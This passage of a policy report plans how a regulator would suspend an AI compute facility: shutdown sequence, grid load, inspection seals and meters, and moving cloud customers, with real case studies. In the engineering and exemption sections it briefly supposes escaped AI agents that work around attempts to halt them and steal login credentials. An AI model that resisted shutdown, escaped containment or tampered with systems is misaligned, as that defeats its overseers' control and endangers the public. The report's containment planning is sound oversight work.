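Perez classes stopping a process plant as a "sequenced shutdown". In a chemical reactor that gives off heat, for example, operators stop the feed first and keep the cooling pumps running until the reaction dies down. If they stop the pumps first, the heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat, and the vessel may burst.

Chips can't heat up uncontrollably in the same way, since most slow down or switch themselves off when they get too hot. But they would do so abruptly, perhaps while writing data. Suppose the developer's halls at the example site give off 160 MW of heat into cooling loops that hold 1,000 tonnes of water. If the chillers stopped but the pumps kept running, the water would warm by more than 2°C a minute, so engineers would have less than ten minutes before it was 20°C hotter.

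Cooling therefore goes last. A sensible sequence for a staged suspension would be:

1. **Freeze.** The operator accepts no new jobs or accounts and blocks deletions. Running work continues.
2. **Save.** Customers write checkpoints to storage that will stay on, and inspectors copy the logs.
3. **Stop the prohibited work.** Engineers end the jobs named in the order and cut that cluster's links to the outside.
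4. **Drain the rest by tier.** Tier 4 stops first and Tier 1 last, each after its own transition period.
5. **Shut down the servers.** Programs stop before the databases they write to, and databases before storage. The login, key and name systems stay on until nothing needs them.
6. **Reduce the cooling.** Pumps run until the equipment has cooled, then drop to whatever the idle halls need.

During an attack, engineers would have to start with the third step and cut the cluster's outside links at once. They would preferably do this at a physical switch that the agents can't control, because Perez warns that a capable system may work around attempts to halt it. They could then pause the machines without turning them off, because a server's working memory disappears when it loses power and may be the best record of what the agents were doing.

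Developers could also use checkpointing as an excuse for delay, for example by claiming that a run needs six more hours to reach a safe stopping point. The plan could allow one hour, after which the developer has to fall back on its last automatic checkpoint. Losing two hours of work on 75,000 GPUs would cost $300,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, which is small for a training run of that size.

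### The risk to the power grid

Power stations have to match demand from second to second. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, supply exceeds demand, so the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines.

One such case occurred on July 10, 2024, when a failed part on a high-voltage line caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 MW of data center load left the eastern US grid. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that the data centers' own controls had switched them to batteries and generators. The utility had disconnected none of the load. Many data centers were set to switch after three dips within a minute and then wait for someone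 to reconnect them by hand, so about 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above its nominal level, and grid operators had to take voltage-raising equipment out of service.

The grid withstood a loss of demand in 2024 and a much larger one two years later. On July 22, 2026, a line failure in Northern Virginia caused data centers to drop about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of demand on the network run by PJM, the regional grid operator. The first group to disconnect raised voltage so much that a second group, of about 1,100 MW, disconnected too. PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

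The example site uses a fifth of the load the grid lost in 2024. If the effect scaled with size, cutting all 300 MW at once would raise frequency by only about a hundredth of a hertz. Local voltage is a bigger concern, especially if other data centers are nearby, and so is an order that closes several campuses or a single much larger campus. Suspending ten sites like this one in the same minute would remove 3,000 MW.

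Unlike a line failure, a suspension is deliberate, so the facility's operator can telephone the grid operator and reduce the load in agreed steps. If the developer's 200 MW load stops in four blocks of 50 MW, five minutes apart, the last block stops 15 minutes after the first. Engineers can cut the outside network links before they start reducing the power, so an attack needn't continue during those 15 minutes.

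Turning the site back on needs the same care. In its review, NERC recommended that agreements with large customers set the rate at which they reconnect. NERC (2026) later reviewed similar drops at crypto-mining sites, including how the load came back. In a May 2026 alert, it also asked grid planners to collect the rates at which data centers ramp up and down, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services. Savalia argues that data centers should provide the grid with a restore sequence as well as a trip setting.

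Most of this guidance isn't yet binding. Federal energy regulators have ordered NERC to submit a first set of mandatory standards for data centers and similar loads by December 31, 2026. NERC's draft criteria would cover sites with a connected load of 20 MW or more, and the example site is well above that. A wind-down plan should already include the grid control room's phone number and an agreed rate for reducing and restoring load.

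### Confirming that the machines have stopped

The utility's power meter isn't enough to confirm that a facility has stopped, because the facility may be running on its own generators. During the 2024 event, data centers with 1,260 MW of load did this for hours, and an inspector who checked only the grid connection would have thought they were off.

Inspectors should therefore read meters inside the building, on the cables that feed each hall, and check the generators and their fuel. Whole-site readings are also too coarse. While the other customers are still using 100 MW, a 1% error would hide 1 MW, enough to run 500 GPUs. A meter on a hall that should be using almost nothing would easily reveal them.

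If the developer's outside network links carry no traffic, it isn't using them to serve users from those halls or copy model weights out. But a training run can continue for weeks with no outside traffic, as long as its data are already in the building. To detect training, inspectors would have to look at the switches that connect the chips to one another, which carry heavy traffic during a run.

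To detect tampering between visits, inspectors could put numbered, tamper-evident seals on the breakers, network panels and rack doors, photograph them, and return at random times. Suppose the developer has 1,400 racks and secretly keeps 14 running. An inspector who opens 100 racks at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 14. Opening 300 raises the chance to about 97%. Meters on every row of racks would be cheaper in the long run, provided the operator can't alter the readings.

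None of these checks can show that the work hasn't moved to another site. A developer with a second copy of its checkpoint could resume training elsewhere the same evening, so the order has to apply to the developer as well as the facility.

### A 90-day suspension at the example site

Suppose the regulator learns that the AI developer is training an unreported model and that the operator falsified records to help. The training poses a continuing danger, but engineers can isolate it from the site's other work. The regulator stops the training at once and suspends the rest of the site in stages, because it no longer trusts the operator to run any of it.

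Assume the developer uses 150 MW for training and 50 MW for its public models. The remaining figures follow from the four tiers and leave out a few megawatts that the empty halls would still need.

| Day | What happens | Power in use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first hour | Inspectors arrive with the order. The operator freezes jobs, accounts and deletions, calls the grid operator and alerts every customer. | 300 MW |
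| 0, second and third hours | The developer saves its checkpoints. Training stops in three blocks of 50 MW. | 150 MW |
| 1–3 | Inspectors check and seal the training halls. The developer moves users of its public models to another site. | 100 MW |
| 7 | Test systems and spare copies of data go offline, with the data intact. | 97 MW |
| 30 | 25,000 research GPUs and the company archives stop. The regulator holds its first review. | 42 MW |
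| 45–60 | 15,000 GPUs that answer live requests stop, along with online shops, payroll and benefit payments. Each goes after its replacement has worked for a week. | 2 MW |
| 60–89 | Ambulance dispatch and hospital records run at the receiving provider, with the old systems ready to take over again. | 2 MW |
| 90 | The old dispatch and hospital systems stop, once the regulator has confirmed that the new ones work. | Idle load only |

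The public models can stay up until the third day because the regulator's concern is the hidden training run. If the regulator suspected the models themselves, the models would go offline on day 0. Copying the cloud customers' data has to start in the first week, since transferring their 60 petabytes over the site's link would take about 20 days even if nothing went wrong.

The benefits agency's last payment run should finish before its system moves, which may mean shifting its deadline by a few days. If the hospital's new provider fails a test on day 85, the regulator can extend the deadline for the hospital alone. The Pentagon's exemptions, which require a plan to manage the risk, are a reasonable model for such an extension. Inspectors can confirm that nobody has connected anything else to the final 2 MW.

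The drawback of a staged order is that an operator that has already lied would keep running part of the site for three months. The regulator would probably need its own engineer in the control room throughout, with authority to overrule the operator's staff.

### The same site under a 24-hour order

Under a 24-hour order, the AI developer would save its checkpoints and lose time but little work. Its public models would slow down or fail if its other sites had too few spare chips. Research customers would also lose little work, though any that hadn't set up checkpoints could lose weeks of results.

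Customers with live services would have much more trouble. Together they would have to find 15,000 GPUs in a day, then install their software, load their data and redirect their users. Most of the online shops and payroll companies could tolerate a day offline, so the serious harm would begin on the second day. The order could also interrupt a benefit payment run.

Ambulance dispatch would fail within minutes of the cutoff unless a working copy was already running somewhere else. Tier 1 has only 1 petabyte of data, which would take about eight hours to transfer if everyone else stopped using the link. Even then, dispatch couldn't resume until someone had connected the phone lines, given the dispatchers new logins and checked that addresses appeared on the map. A small county might have one person to do all of this, starting on a Friday evening.

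Over the full day, the link could carry about 3 of the 60 petabytes. The rest would be intact but inaccessible, because nobody was allowed to run the facility.

Most of the danger to life comes from turning off the last 2 MW. If the regulator exempted Tier 1 and any payment run in progress, a 24-hour order could still remove about 99% of the site's power use. Businesses would lose money and some might fail, but the regulator could issue the order without worrying that someone would die because an ambulance went to the wrong street. This works only if the 2 MW can run separately, and few operators would build a site that way unless they had to.

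### Looking after idle machines

A suspended site needs maintenance if it is to reopen. Many AI chips are cooled by liquid flowing through metal plates, and liquid left standing for weeks can corrode the metal or grow bacteria that clog the narrow channels. During a short suspension, the operator can keep the pumps running slowly and test the coolant regularly, but for a long one it may be safer to drain the loops, dry them and fill them with nitrogen. The plan should specify when to switch methods, perhaps after 60 days, based on advice from the equipment makers.

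Idle halls also need dry air, because water can condense on cold servers in a humid room. Outdoor pipes may freeze in winter without the heat the chips normally supply. Backup batteries lose their charge, and generators need occasional test runs. The operator should announce these runs so that inspectors don't mistake them for secret computing.

A server that has been off for three months has missed three months of security fixes, so operators should install them before reconnecting it to the internet.

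Some repairs require breaking a seal, since a technician can't replace a leaking pump without opening the hall. In an emergency, inspectors could let two people enter together with a camera running, and reseal the door within a day. If technicians had to wait for an inspector, a small leak might flood the hall.

### Reopening or closing for good

What the operator has to prove should depend on why the regulator suspended it. After a hidden training run, the regulator might ask for a year of power readings and job records that match each other. If somebody stole model weights, an outside team could try to repeat the theft. If agents escaped, engineers could recreate the conditions on a sealed network and show that the escape route no longer works. In every case, the operator should also repeat the shutdown drill, cutting off the developer's cluster within an hour while the other halls keep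 running.

The site could then reopen in stages. Shared systems such as logins have to start first, for technical reasons. Customers with the least to lose should return next. Test systems and research GPUs could run for two weeks before shops and payroll return. Ambulance dispatch should come back last, if at all, because it already works elsewhere and a second move would put it at risk again. The developer would follow its own schedule, perhaps 20 MW for two weeks, then 100 MW, then the full 200 MW. Inspectors would compare its reported work with the meter readings at each step, and the grid operator would have to agree to every increase.

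A regulator might forget about a suspended site or find it easier never to decide, so the order could expire after 90 days unless the regulator renewed it with written reasons. Automatic expiry should probably apply only to customers who had no part in the violation, while the developer's halls stay closed until the regulator approves reopening them. Otherwise, a dangerous cluster might restart because an official missed a deadline.

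Some findings should lead to revocation. The clearest is that the operator ran prohibited work during the suspension or tampered with the seals, because the regulator could then place little trust in its promises. Another is a fault that nobody can fix without rebuilding the site, such as a single cooling loop that makes it impossible to stop one tenant alone. The regulator might also set a deadline, say 180 days, for the operator to produce its evidence. Running out of money need not lead to revocation, because a new owner might be able to reopen the same site safely.

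Revocation should set a new deadline for customers to collect their data before anyone sells or wipes the disks. Some customers will have left archives in the building because they expected it to reopen.

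## Moving cloud customers to other providers

When a facility is suspended, cloud customers must move by the regulator's deadline, while everyone else in the building needs the same network link and engineers. Customers who leave by choice can pick a quiet month and postpone the move if something breaks.

### One customer's move, step by step

Take a payroll company that rents 60 virtual machines in the general cloud at the example site. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run many of them.) The company stores 40 terabytes there and pays 200,000 people at the end of each month. Under the 90-day timetable, its old service would stop around day 58. This is a proposed schedule for its move:

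| Step | Days | Operator | Customer | Receiving provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0–2 | Sends the stop date and a list of what the customer runs | Corrects the list and puts someone in charge | |
| Choice | 2–7 | Hands over technical details | Chooses a provider and signs | Confirms that it has room |
| Export | 7–10 | Runs the link and the export tools | Decides what to take and supplies the keys | Checks that the copy is complete |
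| Rebuilding | 7–20 | Supplies the current settings | Recreates networks and permissions | Opens accounts and gives advice |
| Parallel running | 20–51 | Keeps the old service going | Compares the results | Keeps the new service going |
| Switch of traffic | 51–58 | Keeps the old service on standby | Redirects users | Takes the live work |
| Deletion | After 58 | Wipes the data and certifies it | Confirms that the new copy works | |

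Export may be the quickest technical step. If the company gets 10 gigabits a second of the site's link and uses 70% of that capacity, copying 40 terabytes takes about 13 hours. Staff keep changing records in the meantime, so further copies are needed, but these include only the changes. If 1% of the data changes each day, a daily catch-up takes about eight minutes.

Rebuilding is slower because each cloud has its own format for the rules on who may open which files and which machines may connect to each other. An engineer has to translate those rules, and a mistake could lock out the payroll staff or expose everyone's salaries. Some of the work also depends on outsiders. If the company's bank accepts payment files only from approved network addresses, the bank must approve the new ones, and neither the operator nor the regulator controls how quickly it does so.

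The old and new systems run in parallel for a month so that the period always includes a payday. Both calculate everyone's pay, and the company compares the results. Only the old system sends its file to the bank, because otherwise 200,000 people would be paid twice.

The company switches traffic by pointing its web address at the new site. Other computers store the old location for a while, so a day or two before the switch, engineers shorten the storage time to a few minutes. Switching back is easy in the first hour but much harder a week later, because the newest records exist only at the new provider.

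The suspension order freezes deletions to preserve evidence, so the operator should wipe the payroll data only after the customer has restored a working copy elsewhere and the regulator has released the originals.

### Easy and hard moves

Stored files are the easiest to move because almost any provider can hold them. Standard virtual machines are the next easiest, because engineers can copy the whole simulated computer and start it on another provider's hardware, though they may need to convert its format first.

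Software built around a proprietary database, one that only a single cloud company sells, is harder to move. The customer can export the records but must rewrite every part of the program that queries them. AI coding tools may now shorten that work considerably, as Stripe's use of Fable to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day suggests. But someone still has to test the result, and the AI model doing the rewriting may itself run at the suspended site.

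Software written for one type of chip has a similar problem. A program tuned for Nvidia's GPUs won't run on Google's AI chips without changes, and even a site with suitable chips may suit only some kinds of work. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, ran into chip mismatches and latency (delays in passing data) when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data center to its other sites. It rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The site was evidently worth a great deal to Anthropic even though it fit SpaceX's needs poorly, so a plan that only counts spare GPUs could be badly wrong.

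Some customers face legal limits on where they can move. If a hospital's records must stay in the country, it cannot move them to spare servers abroad. A regulator might forbid the AI developer from moving its model weights at all.

Customers without engineers may be the last to leave, even if their software is the simplest. Suppose 1,000 small customers need someone to move them, and one engineer can move five customers every two weeks. Moving them all in eight weeks would take 50 engineers. The operator should contract for those engineers before any suspension order arrives, because a firm approached afterward may already be busy with larger clients.

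### How rarely customers switch

Few customers have practiced moving to another cloud provider. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The CMA investigated the cloud market for about two years, and its *Summary of final decision* (2025) concludes that competition is not working well.

Switching cloud providers is rare for both technical and commercial reasons. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists the cost of transferring data, differences between providers' interfaces, and the complexity of moving workloads, and says switching is particularly rare among smaller businesses. The CMA's later paper, *Actions on cloud and business software*, also blames the way Microsoft licenses its business software for use on the cloud. According to Steptoe, the CMA has since accepted voluntary commitments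 to address its concerns.

The 1% figure measures how often customers switch. Some stay because they are satisfied, so it doesn't show how hard switching would be, but it does suggest that the industry has little practice at moving large numbers of customers. If 1% is a yearly rate, a site with 1,000 customers would normally lose about ten a year. Moving all 1,000 during a 90-day suspension would require a rate roughly 400 times as high.

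### The right to leave under the EU Data Act

The EU has gone furthest in making it easier to leave. The switching rules in its Data Act have applied since September 2025, and they are law. They require every cloud contract to let the customer move to another provider or to its own machines. The text on EUR-Lex sets out the timetable:

- The contract can require no more than two months' notice from the customer.
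- The provider then has up to 30 days to complete the switch. During that time it must keep the service running, give reasonable help, keep the data secure and warn of known risks to continuity.
- If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days of the request. It can then take up to seven months.
- The customer can also extend the period once, for as long as it thinks it needs.
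- The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. After that, and once the switch has succeeded, the provider must erase it.

The contract must list every category of data the customer can take. A provider may withhold data about the internal workings of its service if releasing it could expose trade secrets, but not if withholding it would obstruct the move.

The help a customer gets depends on what it rents. A provider of basic servers and networks must take all reasonable measures to help the customer achieve "functional equivalence", which roughly means getting comparable results from the new service. Providers of more elaborate services, such as databases, mainly have to offer open interfaces and export the data in a machine-readable format. They don't have to rebuild the customer's application or reveal trade secrets. Custom-built services are exempt from some of the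 duties, so a hospital with a system made just for it might get less help.

From January 12, 2027, providers can't charge for switching. Until then, they can charge no more than the switch costs them. Keeping a live copy with another provider is probably the best protection against a suspension, but the ban doesn't make it free. A customer that uses two clouds side by side may still have to pay the cost of sending data between them. A provider can also impose a proportionate penalty for ending a contract early, according to Deloitte Legal.

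In November 2025, the European Commission proposed targeted exemptions from the switching rules for smaller providers and custom-made services, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The exemptions would cover contracts signed before September 12, 2025, and would not apply to basic infrastructure, according to Taylor Wessing. The ban on switching charges would remain.

The Council, which represents EU governments, had a revised negotiating text by June 22, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). Greenberg Traurig report that the text would expressly allow early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. It was still open to negotiation in July, so these changes are only proposals.

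### Why the Data Act fits a forced exit badly

The Data Act's switching rules are designed for one customer choosing to leave a provider that is still running. A customer that gave two months' notice on the day of a suspension order, then used the full 30 days to switch, would finish at about day 90, when the example site closes, with no retrieval period left. If every customer used its right to an extension, the regulator would have to either extend the deadline or override the customers' contracts.

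The Act also puts nearly all the technical duties on the provider the customer is leaving. The new provider must cooperate in good faith, but the switching rules don't require it to have enough capacity. Although reasonable when a single customer switches, this omission is a serious gap when a thousand leave at once.

A compute law could keep the parts that customers can use before an emergency, such as the list of exportable data, the published formats and the duty to support an exit plan. The exit plan duty overlaps with what DORA already requires of financial firms. The emergency itself would need different rules. The law could treat the suspension order as notice, so that the switch starts at once, and let only the regulator grant extensions. It could also ban early termination penalties, since the customer didn't choose to leave.

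### Nirvanix's customers had two weeks

In mid-September 2013, after failing to raise more money, the San Diego cloud storage company Nirvanix began telling customers they had two weeks to remove their data, according to eWeek's *Reaction to Nirvanix Shutdown Reiterates Importance of Backup*. Xconomy's *Nirvanix, San Diego Cloud Storage Services Provider, is Shutting Down* describes customers scrambling to move petabytes.

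Two weeks is very little time for that much data. A customer would have needed to send 6.6 gigabits every second for 14 days to move a single petabyte. The same transfer would have taken 132 days over a connection of 1 gigabit a second at 70% use.

IBM had built a storage service on Nirvanix's platform and sold it under the IBM name (iTnews' *Enterprise cloud storage provider to shut down*), so many customers may not have known that Nirvanix held their data. They could have read about the closure without realizing that they had to do anything.

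Nirvanix pointed customers to storage services from IBM, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also arranged for IBM to speed up transfers until October 15, socalTECH (2013) reported. Nirvanix filed for bankruptcy protection on October 1 and moved the transfer deadline from the end of September to October 15, according to InfoQ (2013). It increased its outgoing network bandwidth, and the data center companies CoreSite and Rackspace offered help (InformationWeek's *Nirvanix Declares Bankruptcy; Customer Data Pours Out*). IBM said it was moving quickly to help its own clients transfer their data to its other storage products.

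There seems to be no public count of how many Nirvanix customers retrieved all their data. Nirvanix sold only storage, which is one of the easiest services to move. No regulator was ordering it to stop, and several large companies had room for its customers. A suspended operator might lack these advantages. Nirvanix improvised the extra bandwidth and the agreement with IBM after the crisis began, but an operator could arrange both in advance.

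*Verizon to Close Two Public Cloud Services* (Darrow, 2016) reported on February 12, 2016 that customers had until April 12 to move their data, after which Verizon would "irrecoverably" delete whatever remained. Verizon could offer these customers another of its own services. A suspended operator could do the same only if it had a second site that the suspension order didn't cover.

### Moving 60 petabytes

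The example site's link carries about 3 petabytes a day, so it would need 20 days to transfer everything if no data changed in that time. If 1% of the data change each day, copying the changes takes a fifth of the link's capacity, and the full transfer takes about 25 days.

The link can carry the 15 petabytes in the two most urgent tiers in five days, and the 25 petabytes in Tier 3 in another eight. Tier 4 holds 20 petabytes, including test systems and spare copies, and most of it can probably stay where it is as long as the operator keeps it safe.

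The operator could also send the Tier 3 data by road, on about 830 encrypted disks of 30 terabytes each. If staff filled 100 disks at a time, at 250 megabytes a second each, copying would take around 12 days. That is slower than the link, but it leaves the link free for customers whose data change every minute. The operator would need to own the disks and copying machines in advance, since a supplier might not have 830 large disks in stock at short notice.

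Each customer's share of the link matters as much as the link's total capacity. If everyone starts copying on day 1, the transfer of a video archive could slow down a payroll company's transfer. The operator should give each tier a guaranteed share and test it, with archives using whatever capacity is left.

### Finding room for 40,000 GPUs

Work on the rented GPUs can move only if other providers have spare chips, however much bandwidth is available. At the example site, the work of the 15,000 GPUs that answer live requests needs to move within 60 days. The work of the 25,000 research GPUs is less urgent.

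Cloud customers looking for a new provider in early December 2026 would have found fairly favorable market conditions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips at SpaceX. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU per hour, against a market rate of $6.53. That cluster alone could handle all 40,000 GPUs' worth of work if the software ran on H200s and the customers could wait until January.

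There are other signs of spare capacity. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who think some AI startups rented too much. Parekh also quotes a JPMorgan estimate that shipments of new AI chips will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

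A plan can't rely on this lasting. Rents for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, had fallen about 9% since early November but were still 48% higher than in late August. A suspension in early November would have left customers looking for replacement chips when rents were near their peak. Taking 40,000 GPUs out of use while their tenants looked for replacements would also tend to push prices up.

The size of each job also affects how easily a customer can move. *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Elon Musk's statement that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk sells this capacity, so he isn't a neutral source, but the pattern is plausible. A hundred customers with 150 GPUs each could move to many different providers, but a research group that needs 10,000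 GPUs in a single network may find only a few sites that can host it, and perhaps none with room.

At $5 per GPU-hour, the 15,000 live GPUs would cost $1.8 million a day at the new site, and all 40,000 would cost $4.8 million. Customers would presumably stop paying the old site once they left, so their extra cost would be the difference in rent, plus any overlapping rent while they used both sites. SpaceX's leases let either side end the lease on 90 days' notice. On similar terms, a customer could return when its old site reopened, but the new provider could also ask it to leave.

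### Reserving capacity, sharing it or rationing it

An operator could reserve capacity at another company's site, which is the most reliable arrangement but by far the most expensive. Keeping 15,000 GPUs idle at $5 an hour each would cost $657 million a year. The receiving provider could rent them in the meantime to researchers who accept eviction at an hour's notice. If those researchers paid 30% less than the usual price, the reservation would still cost about $197 million a year. Reserving capacity seems affordable for the 2 MW of Tier 1 workloads but probably not for GPUs.

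Operators could instead promise to help one another, as American electric utilities do when they lend each other repair crews after a storm. For example, six operators might each have 40,000 rented GPUs, of which 15,000 do live work. If each promised to free 3,000 GPUs when another was suspended, the other five could together take over all of its live work, and each would give up only 7.5% of its rented capacity. Competitors might be glad to help, since they may keep some of the customers, but the operators would need clear legal permission to share information about their spare capacity.

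Under a priority queue, the regulator would rank the displaced workloads by tier, and providers with free chips would offer those chips to customers in that order. The queue would cost almost nothing until someone needed it. Without it, the chips would go to whoever paid most, which might be a trading firm rather than a clinic. But a queue doesn't create capacity, and it can free up occupied machines only if the law lets a provider evict a paying customer, who will want compensation.

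Reservations make sense for the small number of services that can't stop for more than a few minutes, and mutual aid makes sense for live GPU work, while research workloads can wait in the queue.

### If several facilities are suspended together

All of this depends on somebody else having room. A regulator might have to suspend several sites at once, for example because they belong to one dishonest operator or because the same escaped agents are running in all of them. Mutual aid among the six operators would quickly become inadequate:

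| Operators suspended | Live GPUs to rehouse | GPUs the others promised | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 30,000 | 12,000 | 40% |
| 3 | 45,000 | 9,000 | 20% |

This objection is largely right for GPU customers, and better planning by each operator wouldn't remove it. It is much weaker for the most urgent services, because they need so little capacity. Ten sites like the example would have 20 MW of Tier 1 workloads in total, which the rest of the industry could probably absorb if the software were ready to move. Their 400 MW of Tier 2 workloads would be far harder to place.

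The regulator's best option is to reduce the number of customers who have to move. If engineers can isolate the AI developer at each of the ten sites, the regulator can stop 2,000 of the 3,000 MW without displacing any outside customers. If it no longer trusts the operators, it could put its own engineers in the control rooms and let the remaining halls run under their supervision. It could also suspend the most dangerous site first and wait for space at other providers before suspending the next, but only if the danger at the remaining sites is not urgent.

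A compute regulator could order a site to keep certain services running for 90 days, as the US Department of Energy does with power plants that are due to retire. *Costs soaring for coal, gas plants under DOE emergency orders* (Rives, 2026) reports that the department issued more than two dozen of these 90-day emergency orders over 15 months. Utilities spend millions of dollars per order to keep the plants running. The number of orders suggests that officials may find it easier to issue another one than to let a plant close. Each extension for a compute site should therefore name the customers who still have no other provider and give a date for moving them.

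As a last resort, the government could free up capacity by pausing less urgent work elsewhere. A training cluster of 75,000 GPUs could take the live work of five suspended sites if its chips and network were suitable. The developer using the cluster would lose time and expect payment, and no existing law seems to clearly give a compute regulator this power. A legislature that wants the regulator to have it should include both the power and the compensation terms in the licensing law, because nobody will agree on a price during the emergency.

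None of these measures would work if the danger were spread through every site and engineers couldn't isolate it. The regulator would then have to choose between letting the harm continue and cutting off customers who had no other provider to move to.

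## Keeping critical public services running

Ambulance dispatch and live hospital records draw only 2 MW at the example site, but they have to keep running throughout the suspension, even if other providers have no room for the remaining customers.

A regulator could keep critical public services running in four ways. It could rely on a standby copy at another site, exempt part of the facility from the order, move critical services to a receiving provider first, or send in government staff or contractors to run the site. No law appears to provide for any of these at a suspended compute facility. The best evidence on how they would work comes from a fire, a bankruptcy and a hack, each of which left a government trying to protect public services after a supplier failed.

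### The Daejeon fire

The fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon began on the evening of September 26, 2025, with sparks from a lithium-ion battery in a fifth-floor server room. The Korea Times (2025) reported that 647 systems stopped, of which 436 were public-facing services and 211 were internal networks. The outage affected the customs, police and fire agencies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025).

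The NIRS fire directly damaged only 96 systems. Staff shut down another 551 as a precaution, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. Those 551 are the closest parallel to a suspended site, because they were working machines shut down with almost no preparation. Officials needed 13 days to establish that 709 systems had stopped, not 647, as Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reported.

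By October 15, nearly three weeks after the fire, only 309 of the 709 systems were working again (Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire*). If the count of 96 directly damaged systems was right, at least 304 of those still down had not been directly damaged. A suspended site should restart faster because its batteries and building would be intact. Still, the delay suggests that turning machines back on is only a small part of restoring a service.

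Officials gave priority to the most important systems, with moderate success. After four weeks they had restored 34 of the 40 top-grade systems (85%) and 62% of the lowest-grade systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%*. They had expected to rebuild the 96 destroyed systems in another city, Daegu, within four weeks. They eventually moved only 13 there, and the last took three months. The government announced full recovery on December 30, after 95 days.

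G-Drive, a cloud service that officials used for their work, had no backup, and its contents were permanently lost. Officials also lost their email and turned to private messaging apps, while members of the public had trouble booking cremations, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*. Staff kept some services running by hand. For example, when arriving travelers couldn't enter their Korean address online, immigration officers typed it in at the counter, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Korea’s E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). The official figures count systems and don't include an estimate of the harm to people.

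### A standby copy at another site

A standby copy at a second site would have kept many of these services running. The second site receives each change to the data soon after the first site records it, and has machines ready to take over.

If the main system waits for the second site to confirm every change, the two copies always match, but each entry takes slightly longer. For a site 100 kilometers away, the signal's round trip takes about a thousandth of a second. If the main system doesn't wait, the copy may be several seconds behind, and a fire could destroy the record of an emergency call. In a planned suspension, engineers can avoid that loss by pausing new entries, letting the copy catch up and then switching to the second site, while dispatchers write on paper for a minute or two.

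Engineers also have to make sure only one copy is live. If both copies accept calls, two dispatchers could send the same ambulance to different addresses.

The cost of keeping public services running varies widely. Gloucestershire County Council in England signed a two-year, £259,000 contract for disaster recovery, according to Computer Weekly's *UKCloud in liquidation* (2022). South Korea's parliament approved 343.4 billion won (roughly $240 million) for 2026 to improve the government's recovery systems and start moving out of the old Daejeon building.

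Gloucestershire's council bought its disaster recovery from UKCloud, which went into liquidation five months before the contract was due to end. The council's main systems presumably ran elsewhere, so it probably lost its disaster recovery but not its services. A standby site therefore needs a different owner as well as a different building, especially because a suspension order might cover all of an operator's sites. It also has to be able to start without the first site, and the Amazon outage of October 2025 showed that this is easy to get wrong.

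### Exempting part of the site

An exemption lets the critical part of the site keep running where it is. It works immediately because nothing has to move. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, electricity for 2 MW costs about $3,800 a day, and the engineers and inspectors would probably cost several times as much.

The order should name each exempt service, cap the power it can use, forbid new customers and set an end date. Without a cap, the operator could run prohibited work in the exempt hall.

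An exemption is dangerous if attackers may have reached the exempt systems. Suppose escaped AI agents have stolen passwords from a login system that ambulance dispatch also uses. The dispatch software might stay up but give crews the wrong address. That could be worse than an obvious outage, because dispatchers who know the system is down will switch to paper.

Exemptions can also last too long. While the old service still works, a county has little reason to pay for a move, so it may ask for an extension every time the deadline approaches. The regulator could require progress in return, such as a working copy at the receiving provider by day 30.

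### UKCloud: warnings, takeover and transfer

UKCloud sold cloud services only to the public sector, including government departments, police forces and the National Health Service (NHS). Its liquidation is the closest real case to suspending a site that hosts many public services, although UKCloud failed for financial reasons and had not breached a license.

Warnings about UKCloud began a year before it failed, when a company filing in September 2021 showed that it needed £30 million. The next month, sources told Computer Weekly that departments were telling suppliers to leave because UKCloud might stop trading in January. Officials denied this at the time, according to The Stack. In January 2022 an investment firm run by UKCloud's chairman bought the company. UKCloud announced that its future was assured, but then filed its accounts late.

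At the start of October 2022, the Cabinet Office (the department at the center of the British government) began telling UKCloud's customers to prepare for the company's collapse within three weeks, according to anonymous sources. The Cabinet Office would say only that customers knew about the public information on UKCloud's finances. On October 1, the Ministry of Defence started a new 12-month contract with the company.

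The warnings probably helped anyway. Public bodies spent £11.7 million with UKCloud through the government's cloud catalogue in the 2021–22 financial year, or about £2.9 million a quarter. In the second quarter of 2022–23 they spent £552,000. Amazon and Microsoft had been taking UKCloud's customers for years, so the warnings can't explain the whole fall. A compute regulator would find it harder to give such warnings, because a dishonest operator that learned of a coming order could start deleting evidence.

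According to the Cabinet Office's *Annual report and accounts 2024-2025*, the government promised on October 17 to cover any claims against the official receiver, a public official who can act as a company's liquidator. On October 25, a court ordered UKCloud and its parent wound up and put the official receiver in charge. At his request, the court also appointed two special managers from the accounting firm Ernst & Young to help him keep the business running.

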